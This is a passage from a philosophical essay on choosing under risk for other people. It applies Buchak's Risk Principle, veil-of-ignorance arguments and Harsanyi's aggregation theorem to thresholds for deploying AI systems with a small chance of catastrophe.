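The qualifier "within reason" keeps the principle from collapsing into maximin. Buchak distinguishes attitudes that are merely coherent from those that are also reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be coherent, but she gives too little weight to everything that could go well. Likewise, if a pulled muscle is very unlikely, you should apply heat. With the values in the table and Buchak's limit of reasonable caution (a k of about 2.6), you should apply heat whenever the chance of a pulled muscle is below about 36%. A risk-neutral person would do so below 58%.

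Buchak leaves open whether knowing a person's risk attitude means knowing his attitude in general, his attitude to this kind of risk, or his view of the particular choice. She also leaves open whether the chooser needs the person's consent as well as knowledge of his preferences. If knowledge is enough, a good survey could in principle release a regulator from the cautious default, but it couldn't if consent is also necessary, because a survey only shows what people would accept.

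Buchak also says that learning that most people would take a gamble should not sway you if you know that a sizeable minority would refuse. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know, where the fact that most people prefer chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate. Her explanation is that caution is the default for risk, whereas no flavour is the default for ice cream. The contrast makes sense if the chooser owes an explanation to the person who bears the risk, because "most people would have taken that chance" is a weak answer to somebody who would not have. But then it is unclear why the minority has to be sizeable. If a refusal is reasonable, it should make no difference whether one person in three would refuse or one in a thousand.

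### Why bad outcomes need a stronger defence

Buchak's main argument for the principle is that the chooser owes the patient a justification whenever another choice would have turned out better. Suppose you applied ice and the problem was a spasm, so your acquaintance is left in moderate pain when he could have had relief. You can give him a good answer: it might have been a pulled muscle, and heat would then have caused intense pain. If you applied heat to a pulled muscle, you could only say that it might have been a spasm and he would have felt much better, an answer Buchak finds irresponsible.

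Buchak concludes that a bad outcome needs a stronger justification than a good one, which rules out risk neutrality as the default. Maximin fails too, because a person who ends up fairly well off can still ask why he isn't better off, and maximin doesn't account for that complaint. If the person wanted the gamble, the chooser can justify any outcome by saying that the risk was worth it to that person. Buchak picks the most cautious reasonable attitude as the default because some people need less justification for a bad outcome than someone with that attitude would, but no reasonable person could need more, so nobody could reasonably reject the choice as too risky.

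In the deployment example, this would mean that a developer who knows nothing about people's risk attitudes may release a system with a 3% risk of catastrophe but not one with a 5% risk. If the developer withholds the 5% system and it would have been safe, people can ask why their lives are worth 90 and not 100. The developer can answer that releasing it would have meant a 1-in-20 chance of them losing everything.

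### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Both Thoma and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* say that Buchak doesn't justify treating the two kinds of mistake differently. That is a little harsh, since the argument from justification is meant to do this. But its central premise is very close to its conclusion. A risk-neutral critic could say that the size of the shortfall is what needs justifying. In the table, applying ice to a spasm leaves your acquaintance 7 points worse off than he could have been, while applying heat to a pulled muscle leaves him only 5 points worse off. Buchak has to add that how well off he ends up matters as well as the shortfall, and the critic has no reason to grant that.

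Bovens discusses a case that isolates this disagreement. Parents must choose between town and country for a child who has an even chance of being disabled. In town, the child's life will be worth 0.1 if disabled and 0.8 if healthy, and in the country it will be worth 0 or 1. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think the parents should maximise the child's expected welfare and so choose the country (0.5 against 0.45). Bovens thinks they may choose the town. If they chose the country, a child who turned out to be disabled could complain that they should have given more weight to the harm of living there for a disabled child than to the benefit for a healthy one. This complaint applies Buchak's premise to a new case, and anyone who rejected the premise in the shoulder case is likely to reject it here.

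So the asymmetry rests mostly on intuitions about cases, and Buchak's cases don't entirely isolate attitudes to risk. Heat causes the intense pain, whereas ice merely fails to relieve a spasm, so some of the reluctance to use heat may come from a general reluctance to cause harm. Deployment has the same feature, because releasing a dangerous system is an act and withholding it is an omission. A regulator who thinks that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one has a reason for a low threshold that doesn't depend on the Risk Principle, and she should avoid counting that reason twice.

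In a later manuscript, Buchak defends caution another way. She argues that choosing for someone under risk is like dividing goods among his possible future selves, and that the worst-off of them deserves priority. Thoma objects that this would justify caution even if the patient were known to be willing to take risks. Buchak can appeal to her view that only the person himself, not a stranger, may trade away the interests of his possible selves.

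### The cost of playing safe

Choosing cautiously for someone can also harm them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of a financial planner who invests more cautiously than the client would. The client is less likely to lose money but also less likely to make a lot of it, and may fairly complain about the lost chance. Buchak's own example supports caution. If your car's seat belts are broken, you need your passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but you don't need their permission to make them late by fixing the belts first, even if they would all have preferred to leave on time. The example is persuasive partly because being late does so little harm. If a passenger were on the way to a kidney transplant, you could no longer assume that you didn't need permission for the delay.

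The best reply is that the Risk Principle does count lost benefits, though at a discount. If life without the system were worth 50 instead of 90, the cautious threshold would rise from 4% to about 24%. A chooser following the principle would therefore accept serious risks for a large enough improvement. This doesn't fully answer a person who would have accepted more risk but loses the benefit because someone else might reasonably have refused.

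Ordinary moral judgement doesn't always favour caution on behalf of others either. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) describe earlier experiments by Stone and Allgaier on situations where people value risk-taking, such as minor decisions about relationships. Participants judged it *more* inappropriate to make the cautious choice for another person than for oneself. Stone and colleagues count physical safety among the areas where people value caution instead. An AI catastrophe would threaten physical safety, so Buchak's default fits the norm there better than it fits decisions about romance or, perhaps, investment. But advanced AI may also bring medical advances and wealth, and it isn't clear which norm people would apply to the risks and benefits together.

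### When the gamble is the only way out

Hecht challenges the principle in cases where people are badly off. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, she argues that a chooser may take a bold risk for someone whose risk attitude is unknown if the gamble could lift that person above the level of a minimally decent life, to which everyone is entitled. Jonker draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar cases in development policy, arguing that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution when their risk attitudes are unknown.

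Hecht and Jonker would agree about many desperate gambles. If life without the system were worth only 10, even someone with the most cautious reasonable attitude would accept a risk of up to 59%, because they would have so little to lose. They disagree about gambles that are worth less on average than the safe option. Suppose a decent life starts at 50, and a person can have 45 for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of 60 and a 40% chance of 20. The gamble is worth 44 on average, so a risk-neutral person would decline it, as would anyone more cautious. It would be permissible on Hecht's argument, because it offers the only chance of a decent life. Jonker would presumably worry about the possible fall from 45 to 20.

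A defender of the Risk Principle can say that if crossing the line matters so much, 60 is too low a value for life beyond it. Raising the value to 65 is enough to persuade a risk-neutral chooser, but the most cautious reasonable person would still value the gamble at only about 32, so the conflict with Hecht is real. For an AI system, the conflict is also between members of the same public. A person with a terminal illness may have little to lose from deployment and no other hope, while her healthy neighbour could lose decades of life, and a regulator cannot release the system for only one of them.

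### How cautious is "within reason"?

The principle gives a threshold only if there is a limit to reasonable caution. Buchak's figure of five to one is tentative. The table shows what other limits would imply in the deployment example, using risk functions of the form p^k.

| Weight on the worse half of outcomes, relative to the better half | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 1 | 10% |
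| 3 | 2 | 5.1% |
| 5 (Buchak's suggestion) | 2.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1% |

The threshold falls slowly towards zero as the limit is relaxed. Someone who thought it reasonable to care a hundred times as much about the worse half would still allow a risk of 1.6%. If this were the only problem, the vagueness of "within reason" would be tolerable, and much smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of AI risk.

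Unfortunately, the slow fall results from the formula. Mogensen (2022) explains, with Buchak's help, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that the five-to-one limit means r(0.5) = 1/6. The limit fixes the weight of a benefit that has an even chance, but a deployment threshold depends on the weight of a benefit that is nearly certain. Consider someone who gives every benefit a weight of a third of its probability until the probability reaches 99%, and then raises the weight linearly to 1. She meets the five-to-one limit exactly, yet her threshold is 0.15%. Other risk-avoidant people who meet it would have thresholds as high as 6%.

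Buchak could call this person unreasonable, and few would disagree. She points out that, as with risk attitudes, there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable beliefs or values, yet we can still recognise clear cases on both sides. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it gives less help to a regulator who has to publish a number and explain why it is 4% and not 1%. The regulator would need a limit that applies directly to small chances of disaster, and Buchak's figure doesn't provide one.

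### People who may never exist

Buchak extends the default to future generations, whose attitudes nobody can know, and argues that decisions mainly affecting them should be very risk-avoidant. Mogensen objects that this reasoning fails when the decision affects who will exist. To ask whether a person would accept a gamble, you need to know how well off she would be under each outcome. If she is never born under some of them, Mogensen argues, she has no level of welfare there, not even zero, so the gamble has no defined value for her. Human extinction is such a case. A chooser could consider only the people who are certain to exist, but respect for risk attitudes would then have little bearing on decisions about the long-run future.

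Caution about humanity's future doesn't necessarily favour survival, either. Mogensen recounts Richard Pettigrew's argument that survival is a gamble, since the future could go terribly as well as very well. On apparently reasonable numbers, someone who wants to maximise total welfare and is cautious enough should prefer extinction. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to doubt that way of setting priorities, not as a reason to pursue extinction. The deployment example avoids the problem by treating catastrophe as the worst outcome. If some futures are worse than extinction, a risk-avoidant regulator also has to consider whether the AI system makes those futures more or less likely.

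### Guessing the attitude

The alternative to a cautious default is to guess the person's risk attitude, weighing how bad each kind of error would be. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* compares this to choosing between two tests for tuberculosis. One misses 10% of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy ones, and the other misses 1% and raises a false alarm for 10%. The second test is better because leaving the disease untreated is worse than treating a healthy person.

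For one person and one risky option, the calculation is short. Let f be the probability that she would refuse the risk. Suppose that imposing an unwanted risk is c times as bad as withholding a wanted one. The expected cost of going ahead is then c·f, and the expected cost of holding back is 1 − f, so you should hold back if

c·f > 1 − f, that is, if f > 1/(1 + c).

If imposing a risk the person would refuse is as bad as withholding one she would accept, you choose whatever she would more likely have wanted. If imposing the unwanted risk is four times as bad, you can accept at most a 20% chance that she would refuse, and if it is 99 times as bad, at most a 1% chance. The Risk Principle rules out the risk if there is any chance, however small, that she would reasonably refuse it, which amounts to treating imposing an unwanted risk as infinitely worse than withholding a wanted one.

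This version treats all mismatches of the same kind as equally bad, but some are much worse than others. Suppose a system has a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the person is either risk-neutral or as cautious as Buchak's limit allows. If she is neutral, deployment is worth 95 to her, and she would lose 5 points if you held back. If she is cautious, it is worth 87.6, and she would lose 2.4 points if you went ahead. If a point counts the same either way, deploying is the better choice when there is at least a 1-in-3 chance that she is neutral. At a 9% risk, deployment would gain the neutral person only 1 point and lose the cautious person 11.6, so you would have to be about 92% sure that she was neutral before deploying.

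A chooser who works this way can use partial evidence. Under the Risk Principle, being 95% confident that a person would accept a gamble may make no difference, because it falls short of knowledge. The method's weakness is that somebody has to set c, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* points out that this choice itself expresses an attitude to risk. A developer who gives extra weight to unwanted losses, for example, is being cautious about which attitude to use. The method also offers little to a person whose attitude the chooser guesses wrong, and Buchak thinks she is the one the chooser owes an answer.

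Buchak's rule is more attractive when the chooser could easily have asked, or when waiting does little harm. You can ask your acquaintance whether he wants the heat. When asking is impossible and the lost benefits are large, it is hard to see why a small chance of a reasonable refusal should always decide the choice. A high but finite c would keep most of the protection. The chooser would also have to state how many people's benefits she is willing to give up to spare one person an unwanted risk.

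### Risk attitudes for AI agents

Developers already face a small-scale version of this problem when they build AI agents, systems that book flights, make investments or send messages with little supervision. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI-funded set of three papers by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, describes two basic designs. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk and acts as her representative. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, the developer fixes or tightly limits the risk attitude, and users judge the tool by its results.

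On Thoma's distinction, the choice between a proxy, which copies the user's risk attitude, and a tool, which may have a different one, depends on whether users value chances for their own sake or care only about results. If they value chances for their own sake, an agent that gets good results through gambles they dislike has still failed them, so a proxy is better. If they care only about results, a tool with a different attitude may serve them better. An assistant that writes emails in a user's name should probably be a proxy. For investments, one proposed model is the menu of portfolios that ordinary savers already use. In one set of hypothetical portfolios covering 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in the conservative version, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. A saver who sees those figures can decide how much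 growth to give up for a smaller maximum loss without describing her risk attitude in a formula.

The paper lists several compromises between full copying and one fixed attitude for everybody. An agent could copy its user within limits, start from a default and adjust partly to the user, or use more caution when the stakes are high. The paper favours limits on copying, because the user isn't always the one who gets hurt. A passenger who hates being late might want her self-driving car to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, but the other people on the road have not agreed to that. The paper does not go as far as endorsing Buchak's rule for the default, and concludes that the default depends partly on the developer's own attitude to risk. That is acceptable for an agent that reserves restaurant tables, but much less so for a system that could harm outsiders, for the same reason as with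 the permissive view.

Copying human risk attitudes is also technically difficult, mainly because they are hard to measure. The third paper reports that people's choices between hypothetical lotteries predict their real behaviour poorly and vary with the method of asking. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The paper treats actual behaviour and people's general descriptions of their willingness to take risks as more reliable evidence, and suggests sorting users into broad classes as a starting point.

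Even a rough classification of a user's risk attitude can work for an investment agent, because the user can correct the classification or switch agents. She also bears most of the losses herself.

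## What the veil of ignorance can settle

A regulator can't let each person adjust an AI deployment to their own attitude to risk, but she can ask what people would agree to if none of them could favour themselves. The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment for answering that question, in which people choose a policy without knowing who they will be under it. Someone who might be a shareholder in an AI company, or a worker whose job its system replaces, has no reason to favour either.

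The economist John Harsanyi used the idea of a veil of ignorance in 1953, and the philosopher John Rawls named it in 1971. They drew very different conclusions from it, partly because they disagreed about how people should choose under uncertainty.

### Three versions

Harsanyi imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society and knows how good each person's life would be for that person. She maximises expected utility. With n people, each probability is 1/n, and a policy is worth

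(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

where uᵢ is the welfare of person i. This is simply average welfare, and the view that society should maximise it is average utilitarianism. On this view, one person may lose ten points if somebody else gains eleven, however badly off the loser already is.

Rawls calls the situation behind the veil the original position. People there cannot tell how likely they are to occupy any social position. They distribute "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than welfare. They first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then apply maximin to the rest, accepting only the inequalities that most benefit the worst off.

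Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumption that each person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone, but she replaces expected utility with her own rule, risk-weighted expected utility. She also gives everyone behind the veil the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. As a result, everyone's welfare counts, with more weight on the welfare of people who are worse off.

She compares the three views by turning her start-up example into a society. Each probability becomes a share of the population, from the 20% whose lives are worth 1 to the 1% whose lives are worth 7. The alternative policy gives everyone a life worth 4. As with the start-up, the unequal option scores 4.01 for Harsanyi's observer, who narrowly prefers it, and 3.10 for someone with r(p) = p², who chooses equality. Rawls's parties compare the worst positions, 1 and 4, and also choose equality.

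Buchak disagrees with Rawls when the better off have much more at stake. Rawls's maximin rule would require them to give up 2,000 points so that the worst off could gain 10. Under Buchak's rule, with two groups of equal size and her five-to-one limit on reasonable caution, those 10 points count for only as much as 50 points for the better off.

Her argument has five premises:

1. People behind the veil agree on how good each outcome would be for each person.
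2. They assign the same probability to being each person.
3. They maximise risk-weighted expected utility.
4. They have the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.
5. Their preferences determine how society ought to distribute benefits.

Buchak assumes the agreed values and equal probabilities without argument. Together these assumptions let her treat a social policy as a gamble, and the last premise turns people's preferences about that gamble into a moral rule. The extra weight for the worse off comes from premises 3 and 4, which let people depart from expected utility and set how far they depart from it. With a risk-neutral attitude, the same argument would support Harsanyi's view, and with unlimited caution it would support maximin. Premise 4 rests on the Risk Principle, her cautious rule for choosing for strangers, so a reader who rejects that rule has little reason to accept the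 conclusion.

### Deployment behind the veil

Suppose that in the deployment example, with its values of 90, 100 and 0, everyone would benefit equally and a catastrophe would strike everyone together. With no background risk, Harsanyi's version allows a risk of up to 10%, Buchak's allows up to 4%, and maximin allows none. If the background risk is 3%, Buchak's version allows a total risk of up to 6.9%.

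The same risk attitudes give the same thresholds with or without a veil of ignorance. Everyone faces the same probability of catastrophe and gets the same benefit if it doesn't happen, so not knowing who you are makes no difference.

The veil matters when people have different stakes. Suppose that 1% of the population own the developer and would have lives worth 199 if the system worked, while everyone else would have lives worth 99. A risk-neutral owner would accept a 55% risk of catastrophe, and a risk-neutral member of the public would accept 9%. Behind the veil, neither knows which group she belongs to, so the owner's self-interest no longer affects her choice and both accept 10%. But someone with r(p) = p² would accept only 4.7% behind the veil, and not knowing her identity gives her no reason to become more or less cautious.

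Rawls's veil also hides people's psychology, including how they feel about gambles, so a theorist has to assume some attitude to risk on their behalf. Harsanyi recognised this when he wrote, in a line Buchak quotes, that the usefulness of the original position depends on "a satisfactory decision rule".

One could try to keep people's real attitudes by asking the chooser to imagine having each person's attitude to risk along with that person's life. If 60 people in every 100 would refuse a 5% risk, she has a 60% chance of being someone who would refuse. She still needs an attitude to risk to decide whether that chance of an unwanted gamble is acceptable. Buchak mentions the alternative of giving everyone the typical or median attitude of actual people. A regulator could do that with a good survey, but for a catastrophe that everyone shares, the veil would add nothing to the survey's result.

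Rawls did not recommend maximin for every choice. As Buchak explains, he thought it appropriate when people have no probabilities, care little about gains above what they can guarantee, and could end up far below that level under any other option. A catastrophe is certainly far below 90. Indifference to further gains is plausible when the system adds ten points to a good life, but not when it would double the value of a poor one. The lack of probabilities is the most doubtful condition. People behind the veil don't know their chances of being rich or poor, but the risk of an AI catastrophe is a fact about the world rather than about who they are, and they may have evidence about it. If the world already faces some background risk, they cannot guarantee themselves 90 either.

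*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* recommends using maximin to choose the direction of AI development, comparing options by their worst possible scenarios. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's result to a combination of pessimism, ambiguity aversion and risk aversion. If that is right, maximin depends on some of the psychological traits that the veil was supposed to hide.

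In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel proposed the veil of ignorance as one way to choose principles for AI. He thinks that people behind it would probably want AI to be safe, might want opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI do most for the worst off. He does not derive a risk threshold, and people who all agree to reduce the risk of accidents and misuse can still disagree about how much risk may remain.

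### Ruining 5% of people or risking everyone

A hypothetical *selective* AI system is certain to ruin the lives of 5% of people, roughly 400 million worldwide, and gives everyone else a life worth 100. An *all-or-nothing* system has a 5% chance of ruining everyone's life, and otherwise gives everyone a life worth 100.

Behind the veil, the two systems are the same gamble, because each gives you a 95% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 0. The gamble is worth 95 to a risk-neutral person and 90.25 to someone with r(p) = p², so both would accept either system over a guaranteed 90. It is worth only 85.7 to someone with r(p) = p³, who would reject both. No one who considers only her own possible outcomes and their probabilities can accept one system and reject the other. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) makes the general point that this way of choosing ignores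 the distinctions between states and between persons.

There are good reasons to think the selective system is worse. It takes everything from 400 million people to make others better off. Rawls thought it was an extreme demand to ask badly off people to accept their position because others gain more than they lose. He also accused utilitarians of ignoring the distinction between persons by treating trade-offs between people like trade-offs within one life. With the all-or-nothing system, the people who might lose everything are the same people who stand to gain. The objection to the selective system is strongest if its victims are identifiable in advance, because they face certain ruin and would refuse. If the losses fall at random, everyone starts with the same 5% risk, but 400 million people still lose everything for the benefit of the rest.

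The all-or-nothing system is also worse because it could leave no one to help the victims or rebuild, and if it caused extinction, there would be no future generations. Buchak assumes a fixed population, so her comparison leaves out people who would never be born. A regulator who cares about humanity's survival has to add that loss separately.

People's attitudes also suggest that they see inequality and risk differently. Buchak cites a 1993 health-care study by Nord in which participants gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off. Most were much less cautious about risks to themselves. Buchak explains this by arguing that individuals may choose their own attitude to risk, but society must use the most cautious reasonable one when it distributes benefits. She answers Rawls's charge about the distinction between persons in a similar way, arguing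 that you may trade away the interests of your own possible selves, but nobody may do this between different people.

This gives the worse off some protection from a bold regulator. But it doesn't explain why a regulator should judge a risk that everyone shares by a standard meant for conflicts between people. Someone could reasonably use p² for risk and p³ for inequality. She would accept the all-or-nothing system at 90.25 and reject the selective one at 85.7. She can't express that view behind the veil, because a single function has to cover both risk and inequality there.

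The two systems are equivalent behind the veil because it hides who gets what, so their equivalence cannot show that who gets what is unimportant. Nebel quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that the veil achieves impartiality "crudely, like frontal lobotomy". A regulator needs another reason to treat the two systems alike.

### Unanimous preferences and certain losses

Most real systems would have some chance of harming some people. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of ruining a randomly chosen tenth of the population and otherwise harms nobody. Each person faces a 5% risk, so if everyone has r(p) = p², everyone values the system at 90.25 and prefers it to a certain 90.

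A regulator with the same attitude might first rate how good society would be in each scenario. She rates it 100 if nobody comes to harm and 81 if a tenth of people lose everything, because she gives extra weight to the worse off. She then applies the same caution to an even chance of 81 or 100 and gets 85.75, so she holds back a system that everyone wants. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that if everyone prefers one risky option to another before the outcome is known, society should prefer it too.

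A person behind the veil avoids this mistake because she considers only her own 5% risk, but Nebel shows that this person makes similar mistakes in other cases. In one case, Cat and Dan face two equally likely scenarios, and everyone uses weights equivalent to r(p) = p². The policies below are Nebel's, with new labels.

| Policy | Cat and Dan in scenario 1 | Cat and Dan in scenario 2 | Value to Cat and to Dan | Value of the distribution in scenarios 1 and 2 | Value behind the veil |
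|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| B | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 26, 38 | 30 |
| C | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

Behind the veil, society would choose policy C. But everyone would rather have B, which is worth 32 each to Cat and Dan. C is also certain to turn out worse than A, because A gives a better distribution in both scenarios by the same standard that favours the worse off.

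Buchak could give up one of the two principles that this choice violates. Egalitarians sometimes accept overriding unanimous preferences for the sake of equality. Nebel replies that this fits badly with Buchak's argument, which appeals to what society can justify to each person. Her own decision rule also forbids choosing an option that is certain to turn out worse. Nebel claims only to cast doubt on using the veil to support her rule and the extra weight for the worse off, not to refute either.

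Harsanyi's version avoids the problem because the average is the same whether one averages first across people or across scenarios. He also proved a theorem linking average welfare to respect for unanimous preferences. This is an advantage of risk neutrality, though people who think the worse off deserve priority may not find it decisive.

The problem also disappears when everyone has the same attitude to risk and shares the same fate. Each person then faces the same gamble as the observer, and no scenario involves inequality. The problem still affects decisions about systems with uneven harms or benefits, which will probably include most systems that regulators see.

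### Knowing the chances

Even if people behind the veil have an equal chance of being each person, they cannot evaluate a policy without knowing how many of them would be rich, poor or ruined under it. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, the philosopher Paul Weithman (2025) doubts that anyone could know this for rules governing a whole society. The size of each class would depend on people's tastes, the labour market, the level of technology and much else.

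Buchak had anticipated this objection in a 2023 article. She argued that knowing how large the classes are would not tempt anyone to favour herself, so there is no reason to hide that information even if it turns out not to matter. Weithman answers that the original position has to do more than secure impartiality. In his view, fundamental principles of justice should apply to people simply as free and equal citizens. If people choose a principle because it suits the facts of one society, they cannot use it to criticise those facts. For example, a large class of poor workers might exist because employers have too much power. People who chose a principle with that class size in mind would be taking the employers' power for granted.

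Weithman concludes that both the equal-chances premise and Buchak's answer to the objection about the distinction between persons fail for Rawls's question about the basic institutions of society. He allows that her approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources or the costs of limiting climate change. A decision to release one AI system looks more like these narrower questions. But if the system were likely to change who holds wealth and power throughout society, the objection would return, and the regulator would also struggle to predict how many people would end up in each group. For a catastrophe that ruins everyone, the regulator has no group sizes to estimate but doesn't know the probability of the catastrophe.

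Stefánsson considers a middle position, where people behind the veil have estimates of their chances but aren't confident in them. If they must be as cautious as is reasonable, and it is reasonable to dislike uncertain probabilities, then they should also be averse to ambiguity. He shows that this leads to a form of egalitarianism in which the value of one person's welfare depends partly on how everyone else fares. For example, a well-off life adds more value to a society where everyone is equally well off than to one where half the people are worse off.

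Utilitarians reject this. They can derive their view from Stefánsson's version of the veil only by assuming that chances stop mattering once the outcome is known. Suppose a patient dies of kidney failure after another patient receives the hospital's only kidney. On this assumption, it makes no difference whether the patient who died had the same chance of receiving it as everyone else, but many people would think it does.

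Ambiguity also lets people behind the veil distinguish the selective system from the all-or-nothing one. They know that their chance of ruin under the selective system is exactly 5%. If they have two equally credible estimates for the all-or-nothing system, 1% and 9%, the average is also 5%, but an ambiguity-averse person will prefer the selective system. Someone with r(p) = p² would accept the selective system, but would reject the all-or-nothing one if she gave the 9% estimate more than about 53% of the weight. Someone who cares separately about inequality may prefer the all-or-nothing system.

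Stefánsson allows that a reader may take his result as a reason to doubt the veil rather than to become an egalitarian. On that reading, the veil argument is too sensitive to subtle modelling choices to settle disputes between the main theories of distribution. The same seems true for deployment thresholds, because people who disagree about caution can each build a version of the veil that gives the threshold they started with.

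### How people choose behind a veil

Experimenters can put people behind a partial veil of ignorance by hiding which payoff each of them will receive. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, used this method to study how people choose principles for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

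Each participant harvested trees in a group of four for a bonus of up to £1.50, though the other three members were really bots. Some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the members with the poorest fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the richest. Participants behind the veil chose between these principles without knowing which field was theirs, while the control group knew.

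| Study | Participants recruited | Set-up | Odds of choosing to help the worst off, relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with a larger sample | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | no significant difference |

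The estimates from the small studies are imprecise. In study 1, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6. The larger studies still give good evidence that the veil changes people's choices, at least when the principles are described in words.

Many participants also stuck to their choice when the researchers assigned them new fields after the harvest and asked which principle they would now choose. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst off but would now have gained by switching, 66% of the veil group kept their principle, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest but would now have gained by switching, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept theirs.

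Weidinger and colleagues also asked what drove people's choices behind the veil. In study 1, participants' general attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation, while references to fairness in their explanations accounted for 51.2%. In study 4, the figures were 8.9% and 29.8%. They conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness, and that choices behind it don't depend only on attitudes to risk.

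The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers measured risk attitudes with a general questionnaire, but they measured fairness from participants' explanations of the choice they were trying to predict. A cautious person may also describe her caution as fairness. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field they would get, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". That could express concern for others, self-protection or both. The result with known bots could also reflect self-protection, since participants still favoured the poorest fields when no other person stood to benefit.

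An earlier experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues describe, separates the two motives more directly. Participants behind a veil gave more priority to the worst position when their choice affected other people than when it affected only themselves. A regulator who used choices behind a veil to measure risk attitudes would therefore overestimate the public's risk aversion, because some of the apparent caution is concern about inequality.

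In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2009), Kariv and Zame compared the same people's choices in three settings. Participants from UCLA and Yale Law School divided tokens between two accounts, one of which took fewer tokens to fill. In the risk setting, chance decided which account the participant received. In the social setting, one account went to the participant and the other to a stranger. Behind the veil, chance decided which account went to the participant and which to the stranger.

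A completely selfish person should make the same choices behind the veil as in the risk setting, because she cares only about the account she might receive. Many selfish participants did, but a substantial number did not. Kariv and Zame suggest that those who did not may have preferences that break the assumptions of their theory. They also found that preferences varied widely, from utilitarian to Rawlsian, even though participants did not know their own positions.

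None of these experiments offered people a small chance of losing everything in exchange for a modest gain. The participants in the AI studies chose how to share an extra benefit, and the worst result was a small harvest. Their choices are some evidence that people want AI to help the worst off, but a regulator can't use them to decide whether to accept a 1% or a 5% risk of catastrophe.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a wider range of principles, including a hybrid that Frohlich and colleagues found support for in earlier experiments. The hybrid guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare and then maximises the total. The rule is attractive for sharing income, but nobody can guarantee a minimum if a system carries any risk of catastrophe. People behind the veil would have to say how likely the minimum must be, which means choosing a risk threshold.

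## Combining the attitudes of people who disagree about risk

Behind the veil of ignorance, somebody still has to choose an attitude to risk. A regulator could instead look for a fair way to combine the attitudes people actually have. Social choice theory studies how a group's decisions should depend on its members' preferences. Its best-known result about risky decisions is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955, two years after he introduced his impartial observer.

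### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem needs no veil. Harsanyi assumed that each person maximises expected utility, that society does too, and that society respects unanimous preferences, as ex ante Pareto requires. He proved that society must then rank policies by a weighted sum,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the policy's expected utility for person i and aᵢ is a positive weight. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, call this the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. It took economists a while to see its importance, according to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, partly because it did not obviously belong to either welfare economics or social choice theory.

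If everyone finds two policies equally good, society should too, so W can depend only on the individual utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between two policies. An expected-utility maximiser values the toss at the midpoint of the two policies' utilities. This is true for every individual and for society, so when every individual utility is at its midpoint, W must be at its midpoint too. A weighted sum has this property, but a rule that gives extra weight to people with low utility does not.

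People who want society to favour equality therefore have to give up one of the premises. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey describes this as a choice between rationality and the Pareto principle. "Ex-ante egalitarians", for example, keep the Pareto principle and try to equalise people's expected utilities, but society itself then no longer maximises expected utility.

The sum of utilities may not be a sum of welfare, either, because the utilities may partly reflect people's feelings about gambles. Harsanyi assumed that utilities measure welfare, which amounts to assuming that everyone is risk-neutral about their own welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to this step, and *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel, 2024) builds on their objection.

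For people who follow Buchak's rule, the proof fails at the midpoint step. In the deployment example, someone with r(p) = p² assigns a value of 90 both to holding back and to deploying a system with a 5.1% risk of catastrophe, but she values a coin toss between the two at only about 87.7.

Without the midpoint property, the regulator's choice can depend on whether it combines across people or across scenarios first. In a simple case from Mogensen, two people can either have 5 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The total is 11 with the toss, whichever way the coin lands, and 10 without it, so a regulator who adds up welfare within each scenario chooses the toss. But if both people have r(p) = p², the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, so they both prefer the certain 5. The regulator could still choose 5 each because it is more equal, but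 equality won't resolve every conflict of this kind.

### When everyone prefers the worse policy

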